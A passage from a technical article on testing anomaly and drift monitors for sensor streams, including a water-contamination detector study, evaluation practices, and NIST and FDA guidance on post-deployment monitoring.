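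Random audits work much better against faults that last. If a worn bearing affects 5% of the readings in a period, the chance that 300 random inspections all miss it is about one in five million, provided the inspector can recognise the wear. The inspections have to be spread over the period, since 300 readings from the same afternoon provide little more information than one.

An engineer can measure the detection rate directly by injecting known anomalies into the stream and counting how many raise an alarm. If the monitor catches 95 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 89% to 98%. Auditing 100 random readings would establish far less. The result applies only to the kinds of anomaly injected. A test with sudden spikes of 4 standard deviations doesn't show whether the monitor would catch a slow rise, which the updating detector could miss completely.

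To test whether the monitor catches slow faults, the engineer can add a gradually growing offset to a copy of the stream and run a copy of the whole monitor on it. This keeps the test readings out of the live detector's estimate. Engineers who inject anomalies into the live stream instead have to mark them and remove them from quarantine, and should tell the operators afterwards which alarms were tests.

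### A dual-threshold monitor for drinking water

*Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift* (Li, Malialis and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that separates drift from real anomalies by the size of the change. The monitor tracked simulated chlorine sensors in two drinking-water networks. Water companies add chlorine as a disinfectant, and pollutants such as arsenite, a form of arsenic, react with it, so a change in the chlorine level can reveal them. The harmless drift was a sensor error that made affected sensors read 98% of the true value.

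The AD&DD detector runs an autoencoder on each sensor and raises an anomaly alarm when the autoencoder's loss exceeds a threshold. A separate drift test compares the autoencoder's compressed versions of a reference window of 200 normal readings with those of the latest 200. If the distance between the two windows lies between a lower and an upper limit, AD&DD treats the change as sensor drift. It then collects 500 readings, retrains on them and replaces the reference window. If the distance is above the upper limit, AD&DD treats it as a sign of pollution and does not retrain.

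The researchers trained the detector on six months of normal data and ran it on six more months, which contained two episodes of arsenite and a sensor error that began partway through. In the four scenarios where they tried to locate the source, they reported:

| Network and scenario | Possible source locations | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi 1 | 3 | 156 | 7 |
| Hanoi 3 | 3 | 266 | 15 |
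| Zhi Jiang 2 | 5 | 122 | 34 |
| Zhi Jiang 3 | 2 | 158 | 10 |

If these counts are time steps, AD&DD caught 96% to 99% of the 960 polluted steps in each scenario and raised false alarms on 1.6% to 3.5% of the other 7,680, which gives a precision of 78% to 88%. That precision depends on polluted steps making up 11% of the data. If only one step in 1,000 were polluted, the same error rates would give a precision of about 3% to 6%. Li and colleagues think the sensor error probably caused many of the false positives.

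The experiment was also easier than live use. The researchers chose the best drift limits for each scenario by experiment, which an operator could not do before an incident. They removed the trend and the irregular part of the signal before detection, which probably removed much of the noise and slow change. The sensor error appeared all at once, so the study did not test gradual drift.

Slow pollution would be a particular problem for a detector with two limits, because as the pollution's effect grows, the distance from the reference window has to pass through the band that counts as harmless drift. AD&DD may then retrain on polluted readings and replace its reference window, so the next stage of the change starts from a distance near zero. Keeping the original reference window for comparison would prevent this reset.

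Its retraining buffer also needs more protection. After retraining, AD&DD sets its alarm threshold at the highest loss in the buffer plus one standard deviation of the losses. One polluted reading in the buffer can therefore raise the threshold above that reading's own loss. In the simulation, the second episode of arsenite began at least 1,280 steps after the sensor error, so if AD&DD detected the drift within 200 steps, it had finished collecting its 500 readings well before the arsenite arrived.

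The method for locating pollution can also help reviewers. It looks for places upstream of the sensors that raise alarms and downstream of those that do not. A fault in one sensor usually leaves its neighbours' readings unchanged, whereas polluted water should also affect sensors further along the pipe. When the anchor and the updating detector disagree, a reviewer can therefore check those sensors to judge the disagreement without waiting for a laboratory test.

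### Testing the whole monitor

A sound test keeps the data in time order. The engineer trains the detectors on the earliest data, tunes thresholds and other settings on the next portion, and tests on the latest. A random split would put readings from every month into the training data, and much of the drift would disappear from the test.

The test should also combine different speeds of drift with different rates of contamination. Parrino and colleagues cite earlier work that found streaming datasets usually cover either anomalies or drift, but rarely both. Testing drift and contamination separately can be misleading. The next table shows the false-alarm rate and detection rate of a fixed detector that uses the mean and standard deviation of its reference data. The outliers come from N(4,1), and the drift shifts normal readings and anomalies by the same amount.

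| Reference data | No drift | Upward drift of 1 | Downward drift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1%, 95% | 9%, 99.6% | 0.04%, 75% |
| 5% outliers | 0.05%, 76% | 1.1%, 96% | 0.001%, 39% |

With contaminated data and upward drift, the two errors almost cancel out, and the detector looks as good as one with clean data and no drift. An engineer who then cleaned the reference data would see the false-alarm rate jump to 9% and might blame the cleaning. With contaminated data and downward drift, the errors add up and the detector misses 61% of anomalies. These figures are for completed shifts. A test of an updating detector also has to vary the speed of the drift, since that determines how far the detector's estimate lags.

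Precision at a fixed alarm budget is more informative to operators than an average over all thresholds. Suppose the staff can investigate five alarms a day. In the running example, a threshold of about 2.80 produces that many. The detector then catches 89% of anomalies, and about a quarter of its alarms are real. The engineer has to choose the threshold on earlier data, because a live monitor cannot wait until the end of the day to pick the five highest scores. The test should also report how often the monitor exceeds the budget. If normal readings rise by one standard deviation, the same threshold produces more than 50 alarms a day.

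Detection delay needs a similar check. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, chance alone produces an alarm about every 100 readings, so even a useless detector would seem to detect a three-day fault within two hours. A fairer measure is the time until there are enough alarms to make somebody inspect the machine, such as five within one clock hour, which independent false alarms would produce only about once in four months. The results must also include faults that the monitor never detects, or a detector that misses all the difficult ones will appear fast.

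The test should include the people and rules around the detectors. An engineer can replay old data with realistic delays for reviews and inspections, then check whether quarantined outliers were deleted in time and whether a suitable version was available for rollback. The engineer can also repeat the test with one part left out and compare missed faults, false alarms and delay to see whether that part is worth keeping.

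### Official guidance on monitoring

Official documents cover the need for such monitoring more fully than its design. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 87 papers and three workshops that included about 200 outside experts. The report describes validated monitoring methods as "nascent". Its list of unsolved problems includes detecting drift, setting baselines and thresholds, and finding reliable labels after deployment. One workshop participant was unsure what an organisation should do once its monitor had found an anomaly.

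The report by Rao and colleagues catalogues problems and does not prescribe a design. It focuses on generative AI, although they consider its concepts relevant to other machine-learning systems. An engineer could use its list of challenges as a checklist, but the list includes no recommended quarantine period or audit size.

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the FDA warns in the draft that a device's performance may degrade over time and advises manufacturers in general to have a plan for monitoring it after sale. The law firm Fenwick explains in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* that such a plan would cover how the manufacturer detects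 changes in performance, monitors possible causes such as shifts in the inputs, and deploys updates and corrective actions.

The draft was still not final in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Its recommendations would be nonbinding even once final.

Rules for updating a device are more developed. The FDA issued *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* in December 2024, and the Congressional Research Service, in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, dates final guidance on these plans to August 2025. An approved plan includes performance requirements for certain planned changes and lets the manufacturer make them without a new submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective. Refitting a detector on new reference data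 could presumably qualify if the manufacturer had described the procedure and its tests in advance.

The FDA is still gathering evidence about what works in practice. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked what should trigger a closer assessment of a device and how manufacturers balance automated monitoring with expert review. The agency was particularly interested in methods already used at scale in clinics, which suggests that well-documented examples were hard to find. A later discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, includes questions about monitoring after sale and is open for comment until October 19, 2026. Neither document sets out regulatory expectations.
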